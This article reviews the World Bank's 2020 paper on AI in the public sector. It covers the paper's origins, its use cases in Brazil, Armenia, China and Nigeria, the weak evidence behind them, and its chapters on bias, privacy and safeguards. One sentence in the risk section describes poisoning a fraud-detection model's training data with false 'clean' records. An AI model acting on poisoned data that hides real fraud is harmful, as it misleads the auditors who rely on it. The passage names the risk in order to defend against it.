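# The World Bank's 2020 Paper "Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector: Maximizing Opportunities, Managing Risks"

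## How the World Bank came to write the paper, 2019–2020

The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2020) is a guide of just over a hundred pages for governments considering artificial intelligence (AI) for work such as collecting taxes, checking customs declarations, answering citizens' questions and auditing accounts. Khuram Farooq, a governance specialist at the Bank, and Bartosz Sołowiej, a consultant, wrote it mainly with developing countries in mind. The subtitle, *Maximizing Opportunities, Managing Risks*, is a fair summary of their position. They think governments in poorer countries should start trying AI because they may otherwise fall further behind rich ones. They also think those governments need policies, institutions and decent data for the systems to do more good than harm.

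The World Bank is a development lender based in Washington and owned by its member governments. It lends to low- and middle-income countries and advises them, often as part of the same project, so a Bank paper about software can carry weight in a finance ministry. A "client country" is one that borrows from the Bank or takes its advice. According to the World Bank's *GovTech State of Play* (2020), the Bank had financed more than 1,400 digital government projects since 1995, and in July 2020 more than 440 were under way in 112 countries. *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* was intended partly for Bank staff who design such projects, so its advice could reach a government through the design of a loan-financed computer system as well as through a minister's briefing. The advice is not binding, and according to a standard notice at the front of the paper, the findings do not necessarily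 reflect the views of the Bank, its Board or the governments the Board represents.

### GovTech and the Swiss money

The World Bank uses "govtech" to mean its approach to modernizing the whole of government through technology, though elsewhere the word often means companies that sell technology to governments. The approach calls for services designed around citizens, simple and transparent systems, and ministries that plan together instead of buying separately. The Bank has financed digital reforms for decades and describes govtech as the latest generation of them. The World Bank's *2020 GovTech Maturity Index Findings*, which reviewed 198 economies, found that most already had core systems, but that the earlier reforms had often left these fragmented and disconnected.

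In 2019 the Bank's governance department, the Governance Global Practice, set up the GovTech Global Partnership with the governments of Switzerland, Austria and South Korea. The partnership does research and guidance, provides shared tools and training, and helps individual countries directly, according to the World Bank's *The GovTech Global Partnership* page. The three governments and Russia's Ministry of Economic Development paid into its trust fund, according to the World Bank's *GTGP Trust Fund* page. The Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), a federal office that handles part of Switzerland's development aid, also contributed through an "Externally Financed Output", in which an outside donor pays for a particular piece of Bank work. SECO financed the AI paper, probably through this arrangement.

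The paper was one of a first series that the Bank produced with SECO. The partnership's output in its first year also included a report on detecting fraud in public administration and the World Bank's *GovTech Procurement Practice Note* (2021), on how governments buy technology. The programme for all this was in the World Bank's *GovTech Launch Report and Short-Term Action Plan*, which set priorities for the partnership's first two years. (The page footers of the AI paper carry the launch report's title, evidently by mistake, so a stray page is easy to misattribute.)

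The governance department's history probably shaped what went into the paper. According to the World Bank's note, the department was running or preparing 135 GovTech projects in July 2020. Of these, 131 dealt with core government operations, such as budgets, payroll and tax, and only 20 had any element of citizen engagement. The paper has a similar emphasis. Most of its headings for uses of AI cover corruption, customs, procurement, tax and audit, and it gives much less space to schools and farms.

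### The moment: a pandemic, tight budgets and a rush of strategies

Farooq and Sołowiej finished the paper in the first year of COVID-19. The pandemic kept citizens and civil servants at home and drained public budgets, and the Bank saw technology as an answer to both problems. Its blog post *GovTech in the age of COVID* presents the crisis as proof that governments urgently needed modern systems. The paper emphasizes money, since governments under fiscal stress want better services at no extra cost.

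The paper also reflected a fear that countries would miss out on the benefits of AI. Farooq and Sołowiej cite a 2018 forecast from the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add $13 trillion to the world economy by 2030. That figure covers all industries worldwide, so it is little help in estimating what a tax office in a low-income country might gain. Edward Olowo-Okere, the director who led the Bank's GovTech work, warned in the foreword that uneven adoption could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but also wrote that there are "no shortcuts to technology adoption". These two points are in tension throughout the paper, because the countries with the most to lose from waiting lack the data, skills and infrastructure to begin. Farooq and Sołowiej concede that administrations without these are unlikely to benefit from AI.

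As evidence that other governments were acting on AI, Farooq and Sołowiej cite a primer from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. *Hello, World* (Berryhill, Kok Heang and colleagues, 2019) aims to teach public officials what AI is and how to decide whether they need it. It identifies 50 countries, counting the European Union as one, that had a national AI strategy or planned one. In 36 of these, the strategy covered, or was going to cover, the government's own use of AI. Farooq and Sołowiej instead give figures of at least 50 governments in addition to the European Union, and 37 with a public-sector focus. They may have used the online list that the OECD kept up to date alongside the primer, or they may have misread the primer.

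The difference hardly matters. A bigger problem is that the count includes promised strategies as well as finished ones, and Berryhill and colleagues could not tell whether several of the promised ones would cover the public sector at all. They also pointed out that a large majority of countries were not yet planning a strategy. The fifty strategies are good evidence that governments were interested in AI in 2019, but weak evidence that they were using it and no evidence that it worked.

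The OECD team had an advantage in its sources. It talked or corresponded with officials in Canada, Finland, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, among others, and opened a draft to public comment for six weeks. But those five countries are all wealthy. It was reasonable to want a guide for the Bank's clients, and copying the OECD's would not have been enough to produce one.

### Authors, readers and two versions

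Farooq and Sołowiej had two outside reviewers: Aaron Moffatt, chief technology officer of the software company Immersion Analytics, and Brittan Heller, who led the AI practice at the law firm Foley Hoag and had held a fellowship at Harvard on technology and human rights. Five more reviewers came from inside the Bank. The acknowledgments name no officials from client governments, who would have to carry out the advice.

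The paper is intended for non-technical staff and policymakers who are working on digital strategies and find themselves "drawn into conversations on the role of AI". The Bank published it in a series called Equitable Growth, Finance and Institutions Insight, named after the division that works on governance, finance, trade and poverty.

Some sources date the paper to 2020 and others to 2021, but they all refer to the same work. The copyright page, the Bank's suggested citation and the economics index EconPapers all give 2020. The Bank's online repository didn't catalogue the paper until 26 March 2021, and one library record drawn from the repository gives 2021. *Getting to grips with AI*, a chapter for finance ministries from the London think tank ODI, also cites the paper as "Farooq and Solowiej, 2021".

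The World Bank also produced a 13-page summary, *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector Summary Note*, which belongs to a separate series of "Notes". The Bank's document database lists Farooq and Solowiej's *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* as the first of two volumes, and the second is presumably this note. COVID-19 appears much earlier in the note than in the full paper. The description of the AI work in the Bank's *Publications* list repeats the note's wording, so a reader who starts there may mistake the note for the full paper.

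The note is carelessly edited. It expands NLP, the usual abbreviation for natural language processing, as "neuro-linguistic programming", a kind of self-help therapy. Its passage on risks still contains an editor's query, "can you insert what it means in this context". The full paper has errors too, such as expanding GAN (generative adversarial network) as "Artificial Neural Network" in its list of abbreviations. But it expands NLP correctly and gives the sources and reasoning that the note leaves out, so it is the one to cite where the two differ in wording.

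### How the authors worked, and what they admit

Farooq and Sołowiej collected published work by governments, companies and researchers on AI in the public sector, picked out 14 use cases (examples of a government using AI for a particular task), and drew lessons from them. They then checked their findings in interviews with industry experts. They gathered no new data and evaluated none of the projects themselves.

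A synthesis is often the most useful thing for a reader new to the subject, but it has the weaknesses of its sources. Much of what appears in public about a government AI project comes from the agency that runs it or the firm that sold it, and both have reasons to report success. For example, *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* recommends cloud computing, which means renting computing power from a provider over the internet, and its appendix illustrates the savings with charts from Amazon Web Services, the biggest seller of it. The charts show a 51 percent lower cost of operations over five years. That may well be right for Amazon's customers, but a ministry would want a figure from an independent source.

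The interviews do not really fix this. An experienced engineer can judge whether a proposed system design is sound, which the authors say they took special care over, but has no particular way of knowing whether a fraud-detection program in another country caught real fraud. The authors also don't say in the method section how many experts they interviewed, who those experts were or what they asked them.

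Farooq and Sołowiej are open about how little evidence they had. They write that AI adoption was not widespread and that "actionable lessons in AI use are rare among client governments". Public sources also limited the number of use cases and the detail available on each. This is a serious limitation because the paper is meant to advise those same governments. Of the ten countries it lists as adopting AI rapidly, only Brazil, China and Mexico were then borrowing from the Bank. The others, such as Singapore, Estonia and the United States, have tax records, broadband and programmers that many client countries lack. Lessons from them might apply to client countries, but this has to be shown case by case.

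The paper does not cover any one sector in depth. It discusses AI policy only briefly, and the authors promised a more detailed paper on that subject. It leaves out the redesign of administrative procedures, although the authors hold that a review of those procedures must come before any AI system. It also excludes project management, although the technical appendix opens with several pages on it.

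### What the authors mean by AI

Farooq and Sołowiej define AI as the ability of software to carry out tasks that usually require human intelligence, and list vision, speech, language, knowledge and search. Three terms under that heading recur throughout the paper:

- Machine learning is the kind of AI in which a program works out patterns from examples, such as past tax returns that auditors found to be false, where an ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote.
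- Natural language processing is the handling of human language by software, for instance to sort thousands of public comments by topic or turn speech into text.
- A neural network is a machine-learning program made of layers of simple calculating units: numbers go in at one end, each layer weights and combines them, and training adjusts the weights until the numbers that come out are close to the right answer. With many layers in between, the method goes by the name of deep learning.

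The definition is easy to understand, and ODI borrowed it for its own readers, but it is loose about what counts as AI. The World Bank's summary note includes robotic process automation among the standard uses of AI. This is software that repeats clerical steps, such as logging in to an accounting system and posting invoices. Most such software follows fixed instructions and does not learn. It can save a lot of time, and a ministry might do well to buy it first, but its success is weak evidence of whether a machine-learning system would succeed in the same office.

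The OECD's definition is tighter. In the version that Berryhill and colleagues use, an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings, based on objectives that people have set. This definition focuses on the system's output, which is the part citizens encounter, such as a flagged tax return or a refused benefit.

Both works predate ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. Berryhill and colleagues described all AI in 2019 as "narrow", meaning that it could do only specific tasks. A "chatbot" in the Bank's paper is generally the older type, which matches a question to a prepared answer.

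### How the paper is laid out

After the introduction, chapter 2 presents the opportunities and the 14 use cases in 18 pages. Chapter 3 has five pages on risks and covers poor performance and bias, cybersecurity, control and privacy. Chapter 4 is about ethical principles, a central agency for AI, and how to buy and run projects. Chapter 5 has three pages on wider social questions that a single ministry cannot settle, such as unemployment, surveillance and the power of a few large firms. Chapter 6 describes the data systems that the authors want governments to build, and chapter 7 gathers the recommendations. Appendix A is a technical primer on software development, cloud services and neural networks. At 25 pages, it is longer than any chapter, although the paper is for non-technical readers. Appendix B surveys uses of AI by sector.

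## The uses of AI it put forward, and what later became known about them

Farooq and Sołowiej sort the uses of AI in government into seven types:

- Citizen engagement: chatbots that answer questions such as how to apply for a benefit, and software that sorts millions of public comments on a draft policy.
- Compliance and risk management: cross-checking large sets of records for rule-breaking, such as a taxpayer who files under two identities.
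- Fraud detection, prevention and investigation: similar cross-checking by procurement, anti-corruption and audit bodies.
- Business process automation: for example, a program that collects exchange rates from websites.
- Personalized service delivery: automatic alerts based on a person's profile, such as a reminder to renew a driving licence.
- Asset management: tracking equipment across many systems, partly with data from internet-connected sensors.
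- Analytics and decision-making: combining household surveys, school enrolment, satellite images and so on to find the places that most need help.

Compliance and fraud detection overlap heavily, as the authors acknowledge. Some of the examples hardly need AI at all, since any program with an expiry date and an address can remind a driver to renew a licence. The 14 use cases also cover the list very unevenly. Eight of them look for wrongdoing or rule-breaking, and none is about asset management. Brazil, China, Nigeria and Armenia are the only client countries with a case of their own. (The chapter's introduction also promises cases from Uganda and Mexico, but they never appear.)

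### How much the software decides

Farooq and Sołowiej assign each use case a level of automation on a scale by the consultancy Oxford Insights that describes how much of the work people still do.

| Level | Division of work | Use cases at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do everything | None |
| 1 | Software enters and processes data, finds clusters and builds profiles | A medical chatbot in Singapore, a Chinese system for finding similar court cases, a US simulation of tax policy |
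| 1–2 | | Citizen feedback in Nigeria, US tax investigations, an audit tool in Canada and the UK |
| 2 | Software runs routine operations and refers difficult decisions to a person | Armenian tax checks, US border cameras |
| 2–3 | | China's monitoring of officials, South Korea's bid-rigging checks |
| 3 | Computers monitor and run a system semi-autonomously | US checks of tender documents, COVID-19 contact tracing |
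| 3–4 | | Brazil's procurement system |
| 4 | The service runs itself except in extreme cases | A British app for disputing parking tickets |
| 5 | The system never needs a person | None |

The scale measures human involvement, so a simple program can score higher than a sophisticated one. Human involvement is worth asking about in any project, but the ratings are rather loose. Oxford Insights gives fraud detection as an example of level 1, but Farooq and Sołowiej rate the Brazilian fraud-detection system 3–4. They also write that users must interpret the evidence on high-risk firms. If nothing happens to a firm until an official has looked at the evidence, level 1 or 2 seems closer. A minister who saw only the rating might conclude that the system needs little supervision.

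### Brazil: red flags in public contracts

The World Bank's team in Brazil built the Governance Risk Assessment System (GRAS) to find signs of corruption in public purchasing. The team's partners were the federal health ministry, two states (Mato Grosso and Rio de Janeiro) and the city of São Paulo. Auditors worked largely by hand, even though more than 48,000 companies bid for public contracts in the state of São Paulo alone between 2016 and 2018.

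The team pooled 27 datasets with over 250 million data points, covering more than R$500 billion (about US$100 billion) of public spending. The datasets included 15 million electronic invoices, a public register of 30 million firms, lists of blacklisted companies, political donations, and records of 20 million people on social programmes. The system uses them to calculate 225 red flags, which are patterns that suggest possible fraud and need a human check. The team converts each new set of spending records into a common format so that it can run the same program on them without rewriting the calculations for every state.

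Farooq and Sołowiej list four methods but don't say which flags rely on which methods. Graph theory treats people and firms as points and the ties between them as lines, so that a program can find hidden links. Clustering groups similar records together. Regression estimates how one quantity, such as a price, usually varies with others, which makes an odd price stand out. Supervised machine learning is trained on examples that people have already labelled, for instance as known frauds.

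The most quoted flag needs none of the last three. It picks out firms whose owners work for the agency that is paying them, and the heart of it is a match between two registers:

1. The business register gives the owners of each firm that has won a contract.
2. The program looks for each owner in the register of public employees, ideally by a personal identification number.
3. Where it finds a match, it compares the owner's employer with the agency named in the contract.
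4. If the two are the same, it raises a flag.

This found more than 500 firms, with contracts worth over R$4.5 billion. The system also flagged 857 companies that had won against bidders they shared a partner with, and 450 firms with a partner who received Bolsa Família, Brazil's cash benefit for poor families. Such a partner may be a "strawman", someone who lends their name to hide the real owner.

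Lewis Rangott, who runs corruption prevention at the anti-corruption commission of New South Wales in Australia, called this a "relatively basic use of technology" because the system compared one pool of data with another (Rangott, 2024, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, a set of answers to a parliamentary inquiry). That description fits the flag on public servants, which he had in mind, but it fits the collusion flags less well, since some of them look for suspicious patterns across many bids. A basic technique may be what a government with few data scientists needs. But because the technique was basic, the 500 firms are evidence for joining up registers more than for AI.

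The paper gives no error rate for the flags and does not report how many led to an investigation, a conviction or the recovery of money. Even a small error rate matters at this scale. If, for example, matching went wrong for one firm in 1,000, a check of the 750,000 firms that the Bank's team had analysed and mapped would produce 750 false flags. The true rate for this flag must have been lower, because the system reported only about 500 firms in total, but a rate of one in 3,000 would still produce 250 false flags, about half of that total. Even a correct match does not prove corruption, since the owner might hold a tiny share or have had no say in the contract.

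Farooq and Sołowiej report that in 2016 the US tax agency's program for reviewing returns produced more than 693,000 leads on identity theft, with an accuracy of 62 percent. That means over 260,000 leads were wrong, at an agency with better records than most client countries have. Such leads can still be useful if checking them costs little and nobody is harmed in the meantime, but an agency has to budget for the checking.

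GRAS was still a prototype in March 2022, according to the World Bank's *Governance Risk Assessment System Brazil Scale-Up* (2022). A US$130,000 grant was meant to turn it into a working system, with targets of five governments using it and one new investigation. Pilots followed in late 2022 in Mato Grosso, Rio de Janeiro state, and the cities of São Paulo and Porto Alegre. The high counts in the 2020 paper therefore came from a prototype, before these governments had put it into use.

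The World Bank's *Governance Risk Assessment System (GRAS)* (2023) is much franker about the limits. It calls false positives inevitable, warns that a single red flag may produce many of them, and advises investigators to look for several flags on the same firm. In an example from Rio de Janeiro, auditors had received a tip about a catering company with 11 contracts worth more than R$16 million. GRAS showed that the company was also registered to repair ships and sell chemicals, that one shareholder received Bolsa Família welfare payments, and that the other was a social worker at a federal hospital. Most of the company's contracts were for hospital food, and the shareholder on Bolsa Família had also supplied a local politician's campaign. None of these facts is damning alone, but together they justify an investigation. However, the auditors had the tip before they used GRAS, and the report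 does not say how the case ended.

The same report offers the best evidence that the system has been useful in practice. In one pilot state, analyses with GRAS informed two Federal Police investigations and helped uncover groups of shell companies and a money-laundering chain. GRAS also found about 800 firms that had won contracts while under official sanctions. Agencies had failed to check a blacklist as the rules required, and a simple automatic lookup might have prevented this. The other results are counts of flagged firms, and several of these counts had already appeared in the 2020 paper.

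The 2023 framework has 60 core red flags, but the total probably hasn't fallen far from 225, as Ortega Nieto (2024), who led the team, still counted more than 200 in a December 2024 presentation. Since the pilots, a Bank loan has paid for connecting GRAS to government platforms in Paraíba state, and the Bank is talking with over a dozen countries, according to the World Bank's *Data analytics against corruption*. This post repeats the figure of 500 firms, again without giving the number of cases investigators confirmed.

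### Armenia: a sixfold rise or a pilot?

The Armenian case deals with a problem familiar to many tax agencies. Small businesses pay lower rates as long as their revenue stays below a threshold. An owner who is about to cross it can open a second firm in a relative's name and split the sales between the two, so that both stay below it.

Armenia's State Revenue Committee looks for signs that several firms are really one, such as having the same founders, declaring the same employees, selling goods from the same warehouse or running their cash registers at the same address. The registers are connected to the agency's servers, so it can check for false sales. If a register prints nothing all day and then prints 100 or 200 receipts in an hour or two, a monitoring centre automatically asks the owner to explain, and cases without a reasonable explanation go to audit. The agency also compares reported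 sales with water, electricity and gas bills, since a busy bakery, for example, would normally have an electricity bill.

These checks are sensible, and an experienced auditor could write most of them as fixed rules. Farooq and Sołowiej list natural language processing, data mining and cluster analysis among the methods, but little of what they describe requires a program that learns.

They report that the agency cut the number of audits by a factor of about 2.5, while the average extra tax from each audit kept growing. The agency also went from 52 local offices in 2009 to two in 2017. Without the total yield and the costs, it's impossible to tell whether the change in audits was worthwhile. If an agency reduces its audits from 100 to 40 and the average yield doubles, its total yield from audits falls by a fifth. That might still be worthwhile if the audits were expensive, or if honest firms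 now escape a pointless inspection. An agency can also close offices because taxpayers file online, with no help from AI.

According to the World Bank's summary note, AI helped the Armenian agency "increase its revenue by 6 times". The note gives no period, starting figure or method, and refers readers to a Bank event for details. The full paper's account of the Armenian case does not include this figure.

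Farooq later gave a very different account. In a World Bank blog post, *AI to modernize tax administration*, he and his colleague Arman Vatyan wrote that Armenia "is now piloting the use of AI" and that audit planning had traditionally been manual, with some automation. They think it reasonable to expect a 10–15 percent increase in tax compliance, but don't show how they reached this forecast.

Other evidence also suggests there was a pilot. In March 2024 the IMF sent two experts to Yerevan, partly to give the agency results from a machine-learning model for selecting audits. The agency also worked with data scientists at the American University of Armenia, and the two institutions signed a memorandum of understanding at an AI workshop in April 2025, according to the university's *AUA and SRC Sign MoU* (2025).

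None of this explains where the sixfold figure came from. Part of the answer may be that the note and the blog post use "AI" differently. The note seems to count the connected cash registers and rule-based checks of the 2010s, whereas the post is about newer software that reads invoices and detects fraud rings. The figure might also refer to something narrower than total revenue, such as the money recovered through certain audits. But if audit planning was still largely manual when the pilot began, AI can hardly have increased tax revenue sixfold across the country years earlier. Other governments should not use this number to justify a project.

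An independent assessment in May 2025 found that Armenia's tax agency had good digital services but weak auditing. Hardy, Berglund and colleagues (2026) scored it from A to D on 32 indicators in *Tax Administration Diagnostic Assessment Tool Performance Assessment Report*, written for the IMF. It got an A for refunds, because automated risk checks let it process 98 percent of value-added tax refunds within 30 days. Its score for large-scale data matching had improved from D in 2016 to C, and the main obstacle was poor access to bank information. Its score for the checks meant to catch inaccurate tax returns, however, had dropped from B to D. The 2020 paper had held Armenia up as an example of choosing audits by risk, but the assessment found that the audit programme did not select enough of its cases this way and that nobody had evaluated whether the programme worked.

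### China and Nigeria

"Zero Trust", a Chinese system for monitoring officials, is the most intrusive of the 14 cases. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. It can cross-check more than 150 government databases for things like property transfers, a sudden rise in an official's savings, a new car, or a bid for a public contract in a relative's name. It then estimates how likely the conduct is to be corrupt and alerts other officials to the most likely cases.

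The system identified 8,721 officials in 30 counties and cities as suspects. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. This may be because the system mostly caught small offences or because the party was lenient. Farooq and Sołowiej don't say how many of the suspects were innocent or how many officials the system had screened. Officials resented the system, and by 2020 its survival was already uncertain. This is a warning for other governments even apart from the surveillance, because an anti-corruption tool depends on the cooperation of the people it watches.

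The Nigerian case is much smaller. In May 2020, a Bank team and the organization Data Science Nigeria spent four weeks collecting citizens' views on public works at 77 locations in Edo State through a mobile app called DataCrowd. The app picked out keywords from the comments and rejected reports sent from outside the right area. A tool for judging whether comments were positive or negative had been built but was not part of the pilot, and developers were still training another to classify photographs of public works. The location check only compares coordinates with a boundary, so the AI in this pilot consisted mainly of keyword summaries.

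Project managers could use the feedback to confirm the location, quality and completion of works, which is somewhat useful in places that inspectors seldom visit. But the paper does not report how many people responded, or whether their comments revealed any faulty roads or missing buildings. The team planned to expand to about 350 locations and three more states.

China's courts are an example of a different problem, measuring the wrong thing. The Supreme People's Court wanted judges to decide similar cases alike. It first had superior courts review judgments online, but dropped this because it caused delays and improper interference. The Similar Cases Push System instead searches a database of past judgments, shows the judge the relevant ones and fills in a draft. According to a newspaper report that Farooq and Sołowiej cite, it cut the time to write a judgment by 70 percent. They give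 no evidence on whether judgments became more consistent, which was the system's purpose. The time saved might even be a bad sign, if it came from hurried judges simply accepting the draft.

### How strong is the evidence?

The Bank was involved in three of the four client countries' cases. It built the Brazilian system, helped run the Nigerian pilot and supported the technology in Armenia. The Bank was therefore partly reporting on its own work, although this does not make the figures wrong. Few of the cases have a comparison group of similar offices or taxpayers without the system. When revenue goes up after a tax agency installs new software, the cause might be the software, economic growth, a new law or stricter managers.

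The chapter's two clearest comparisons come from outside government offices. In a London contest, software predicted the outcome of insurance complaints correctly 86.6 percent of the time, against 66.3 percent for 100 lawyers. In a simulated economy, an AI-designed tax policy achieved a better trade-off between equality and productivity than a leading economist's formula. A finance ministry could learn little from either result about what it would get for its money.

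Five years later the evidence had not improved much. ODI's 2025 review of AI in public finance covers many more examples, including a chatbot at the French finance ministry that handled 77 percent of about a million questions on electronic invoicing in 2023. But the review had to rely mostly on announcements of policies and new projects. Based on a 2024 survey of OECD countries, it concludes that there is "little evidence" on the costs and benefits of using AI to manage public money. It also notes that programs trained on known cases of corruption may learn to find only the kinds that investigators already find. Georgia's treasury and Turkey's finance ministry were getting better results with AI than with their older methods, but both were still testing it.

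The World Bank's *Institutions in Action* (2025), a brief about a project in Georgia, similarly describes AI tools for tax audits as having limited validation. Tax agencies often start from scratch, without shared models or published performance reports to learn from.

At least one large experiment has now compared tax audits chosen by an algorithm with those chosen by inspectors, and its result is discouraging. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*) worked with Senegal's tax administration, where inspectors picked half of the annual audit programme and an algorithm picked the other half by giving each taxpayer a risk score. The audits picked by the algorithm detected 47 percent less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out. A Bank analytics team has since checked that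 the code reproduces the results (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*).

The researchers estimated that modern machine learning would have detected only moderately more evasion than the risk score did. In their view, inspectors knew things about local firms that the data did not contain. The result might not carry over to Armenia, where connected cash registers and electronic invoices give an algorithm much more data. But many client countries are probably more like Senegal, where the score did worse than the inspectors' own judgment, so the result gives them little reason to buy a new system.

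AI has done better at the more routine task of coding survey answers. The International Growth Centre (IGC), which advises governments on economic policy, tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, with Zambia's statistics agency. Survey staff there use 300-page manuals to turn people's descriptions of their work into standard codes. According to the IGC's *From promise to practice*, the model beat human coders at classifying industries and broad occupations, and could save about 130 workdays a year if the agency adopted it. The researchers had expert answers to compare the results with, and a wrong code does not trigger an audit.

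## The risks it named and the safeguards it proposed

An AI error does more harm in a decision about benefits, where it can leave a family without an income, than in assigning job codes in a survey. The World Bank's paper covers such risks in two chapters, divided by who must act. Agencies that run AI systems must manage performance and bias, cybersecurity, control and privacy. National governments must address inequality, control and the concentration of wealth.

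"Control" appears in both lists but means different things. For an agency, it means being able to manage software that acts on its own. The example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and share prices briefly collapsed. The paper mistakenly calls this collapse market inflation. At the national level, control means the power that AI gives some people over others, through surveillance, targeted disinformation and autonomous weapons.

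Much of the cybersecurity advice, such as watching for phishing, restricting access and keeping backups, would apply to any computer system. Farooq and Sołowiej point out that the NotPetya attack, one of the main examples, did over $10 billion of damage without using any AI. Forged training data is a danger more specific to machine learning. For example, a corrupt contractor could add false "clean" records to a fraud-detection system's training data so that it learns to ignore a real scheme.

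To protect privacy, *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* suggests scrambling names and ID numbers with a function that always turns the same input into the same string. An agency can then match someone's records without seeing the name. This is worth doing, but a birth date, a village and an occupation together may still identify a person. It also praises Singapore's contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, for tracing people "without infringing on privacy". In January 2021 the Singapore government disclosed that the police could obtain the app's data for criminal investigations, a use that the app's good design had not ruled out.

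At the national level, Farooq and Sołowiej worry most about countries that compete on cheap labour, such as those that make garments or host call centres. They cite a McKinsey estimate that automation could replace up to 30 percent of jobs by 2030. They think governments should favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them, and pay for training. The distinction is hard to apply, because the same chatbot may help a clerk in one office and replace one in the next. They also expect money to flow from developing countries to the few rich-country firms that own the data centres. They do little more than mention competition and tax policy as remedies, and their advice to rent cloud computing would send some of that money to the same firms.

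### How a qualified applicant gets refused

The paper gives only one clause to its example of unethical AI in welfare, a biased decision against an applicant from an ethnic minority. It doesn't develop the example, but its account of bias suggests how such a decision could happen.

Suppose a ministry trains a program on ten years of its own welfare decisions. The records contain few members of an ethnic minority, because many of them live far from a welfare office and never applied. Caseworkers turned down many of those who did apply because they had no birth certificate or payslips, even if they were poor enough to qualify. The records are therefore a bad guide to who was in need, and the program learns to repeat the refusals. Deleting ethnicity from the data may not help, because a home district or an irregular income can serve as a proxy for it. When a new applicant who qualifies gets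 a low score and a busy official accepts it, the refusal becomes part of the records used to train the next version.

Farooq and Sołowiej warn of statistical bias, which comes from incomplete or inaccurate data; cognitive bias, which comes from developers' assumptions; and economic bias, in which firms manipulate data or algorithms for profit. Their real-world example is COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict which offenders would commit another crime. An analysis found that it wrongly labeled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants.

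Some of the paper's advice would not help the refused applicant. The paper says more data is better and good data comes from official government sources, but a million official records can all miss the same people. It also recommends building competing systems for the same problem, as Singapore and Israel do. This could expose a bias if the systems learn from different data, but two programs trained on the same ministry's refusals will probably make the same mistakes.

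A ministry also has to decide what it means by fair. For example, a program might screen 1,000 applicants from the majority, of whom 100 don't qualify, and 1,000 from the minority, of whom 300 don't. If, in each group, it catches 80 percent of the unqualified applicants and 80 percent of its refusals are correct, it wrongly refuses 20 of the 900 qualified applicants from the majority (2.2 percent) and 60 of the 700 from the minority (8.6 percent). When the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, no program that makes wrongful refusals can equalize all three rates. Under the paper's fairness principle, agencies should minimize bias, but the principle doesn't specify which rate a ministry should put first.

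### Black boxes and who answers for them

Farooq and Sołowiej describe AI software as a "black box" whose opacity makes it hard for policymakers and auditors to detect bias in the design. This is right for deep learning. According to the OECD's 2025 chapter *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, even scientists who work on these models don't understand their inner workings. But the description is too sweeping for AI in general, since an official can read a list of fixed rules or a short decision tree.

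Outsiders can't examine even a readable program if the vendor keeps the code secret. Publishing the code solves that problem, but an auditor would learn very little from the millions of weights in a neural network. The auditor would need to test the program on many cases and look for patterns in the errors. For a welfare ministry, the easiest remedy may be to choose a simpler program.

Opacity weakens accountability because everyone involved can blame someone else. The official can say they followed the score, the vendor that it used the ministry's data, and the ministry that it trusted the vendor. The applicant cannot dispute the reason for the decision without knowing what it was. The OECD adds that officials may trust a flawed system because they cannot see its flaws.

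"Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector" calls "full disclosure of the datasets and algorithms" the key to managing bias. Taken literally, this would require a welfare ministry to publish its applicants' records. It also conflicts with the recommendation in the paper's risk framework to restrict information about how a system works so that attackers can't exploit it. A ministry could get most of the benefit by publishing a description of the data, the main rules and the test results, and giving auditors confidential access to the rest.

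### The safeguards on offer

Farooq and Sołowiej's risk mitigation framework has five kinds of standard. In the text, they attribute it to the US Department of Homeland Security, but the source line beneath the framework names Oxford Insights.

| Type of standard | What it covers | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics and research | The quality of the analysis, and whether people can examine the algorithm | Exposes faulty reasoning and makes the system harder to deceive |
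| Legal and regulatory | Oversight, privacy and consent | Clarifies liability for mistakes |
| Moral and ethical | Fail-safes against immoral actions | Makes harm less likely if an attacker gets in |
| Technical and industry | Performance on the task, such as a low number of false positives | Keeps the system reliable when someone tries to fool it |
| Data and information security | The protection, sharing and use of data | Keeps attackers away from the system and its training data |

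The framework's benefits all concern risk "from an adversary", meaning someone who attacks or deceives the system. This is useful for a border agency, but nobody attacked the welfare system that refused a qualified applicant. The framework needs a lot of adapting to cover that kind of harm, which is the kind discussed most in the paper.

"Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector" identifies eight ethical principles in common use among governments and international bodies: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency, fairness, human control, professional responsibility and the promotion of human values. In detail, these would give people strong rights to find out that AI had made a decision about them, have a human review it, or opt out of automated decisions altogether.

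The privacy principle requires individual consent for any use of personal data. This can't be right for many of the paper's own use cases, because tax evaders wouldn't agree to an audit, nor strawmen to a search by the Brazilian procurement system. A fraud check normally needs a basis in law instead of consent, with limits on what the agency may do with the data, and the principle should have included this requirement.

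An algorithm impact assessment turns principles into questions that an agency must answer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* uses Canada's as its model, an online questionnaire that scores each system's level of risk. The assessment makes officials think about who could be harmed before they have spent the whole budget. Its weakness is that the agency that wants the system usually fills in the form. The paper also recommends peer review and public involvement, which could correct for this if the reviewers are free to say no.

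### One welfare system, from plan to appeal

If the ministry from the earlier example wanted a program to recommend who should receive a benefit, it would start with an impact assessment. The system would get a high score because a mistake could take away someone's income. The ministry would then consult groups that represent applicants, including the minority, and someone might mention the missing birth certificates. The ministry would drop the old decisions as training data and have caseworkers re-examine a sample of applications properly, with home visits.

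To meet the technical standard, the team then runs the program on cases with known answers and counts wrongful refusals in each group. To meet the security standard, the team restricts and records changes to the training data. The moral standard requires a fail-safe. A sensible one would let the program approve clear cases but send every possible refusal to a caseworker, which also satisfies the principle of human control.

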